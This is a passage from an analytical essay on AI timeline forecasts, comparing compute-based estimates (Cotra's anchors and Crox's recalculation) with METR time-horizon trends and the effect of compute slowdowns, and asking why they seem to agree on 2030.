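|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

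(Cotra's own median was later, around 2050, because she used a fuller model and averaged over more anchors than these.)

The average of the three dates is about 2041 at the slower growth rate and 2031 at the faster one. These match the dates for the medium range alone because the short and long ranges offset each other. Correcting the growth rate moves the medium date by ten years, far more than dropping both of the other ranges moves the average.

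The effects cancel only if both the short and long ranges are dropped. If new evidence ruled out only the long range, the average would move three years earlier at the slower growth rate and between one and two years earlier at the faster one. The choice of range matters a great deal to someone convinced that one is correct, because the short and long dates are 13 years apart at the slower rate and seven at the faster one. The medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of Alexander's twelve. Even seven years matters a lot to anyone making plans in 2026, when the short date is two years away.

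Another reason growth rates caused the trouble and H didn't is that Cotra gave H a very wide range, so her forecast already allowed for being wrong about it. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who noticed that her model used a single fixed value for the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore didn't allow for error in that rate. This is a good criticism of how she handled algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show that H is unimportant.

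Alexander's main evidence for the diagnosis is a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. Davidson's model used the same method as Cotra's to set its training requirement, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, so it inherited her assumptions about H. But the newer growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also cut the computation needed for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², based on a judgment that 2024 AIs could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

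That cut is a factor of 5,000, slightly more than the gap between Cotra's medium and short ranges. The corrected forecast therefore does depend on the size of the training requirement, which in turn depends on H. Crox replaced a number that depended on H with one that depended on what existing AIs could do.

### Two forecasts of 2030

METR's original trend gave the same date. In January 2026, Kwa gave 2030 as the year when a straight extrapolation reaches 167 hours. One forecast started from the computing power of the brain and the other from the time people take to do software tasks, so their agreement can look like confirmation.

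The two forecasts have some separate inputs. An error in METR's figures for how long tasks take people wouldn't affect an estimate of the brain's computing power, and an error in H wouldn't affect METR's trend. But both forecasts depend on the computation available to AI companies continuing to grow.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how strong the connection might be. In their model, T50 depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve when researchers have more compute for experiments. Given this model and the steady growth rates of T50 and compute from 2019 to 2025, T50's growth rate has to be proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast (in doublings per year), so does T50, and the years left double in both formulas at the start of this section. Forecasts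 made with the two formulas on the assumption of no slowdown would therefore still agree with each other even though both were too early.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but not in algorithms. T50 grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling T50 took about 4.6 times as much compute. The fit was good, though T50 levelled off somewhat for the largest models. But they estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

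The Llama models in this test all trained on the same text, and nearly all of that training gave feedback at every token. H must therefore have been about the same for all of them. The larger models still had longer T50s, so more computation can evidently lengthen T50 without a longer H.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month T50 arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month T80 arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The slowdown would also push back a compute-based forecast of 2030, so that forecast's agreement with METR's trend is not evidence against a slowdown.

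The model assumes that computation, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of computation cuts the growth of T50 by 45% instead of 50%. Neither version includes AI doing the research, which now looks like the more important case.

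Recent progress has outpaced growth in computation. Epoch AI found that growth in its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR concluded that training compute didn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, although the public version of its report omits the evidence. Better training methods affect both kinds of forecast, because they raise T50 and count as algorithmic progress in a compute forecast. The two forecasts would therefore still share a cause even if computation mattered less than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

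The two dates could also have agreed easily. On METR's original trend, using a threshold of one working week instead of one month would have made the date 14 months earlier, and using one working year would have made it 25 months later. The compute forecast could have given any date from 2028 to 2035, depending on H. Crox's recalculation came after AI had improved much faster than Cotra expected, and it used a judgment about what current AIs could do. The forecasts also predict different things, because an agent that completes half of a set of month-long software tasks is much less capable than an AGI.

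The AI Futures Project also found that different methods agreed. In August 2026 its forecasts from T50, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder, and Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck by this. The forecasters called the agreement somewhat encouraging, but admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. All three methods also fed into the same model of how computation and algorithms grow. Less than three months later, METR's findings about Anthropic persuaded the group that this model had underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

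The forecasts no longer agree on 2030 either. At the latest reported rate, T50 will pass 167 hours in 2027, about three years before the corrected compute forecast's date for AGI. If agents pass that mark and the economy changes little, then either METR's threshold was too low or its tasks were too unlike real work, and neither would be a reason to change an estimate of H.
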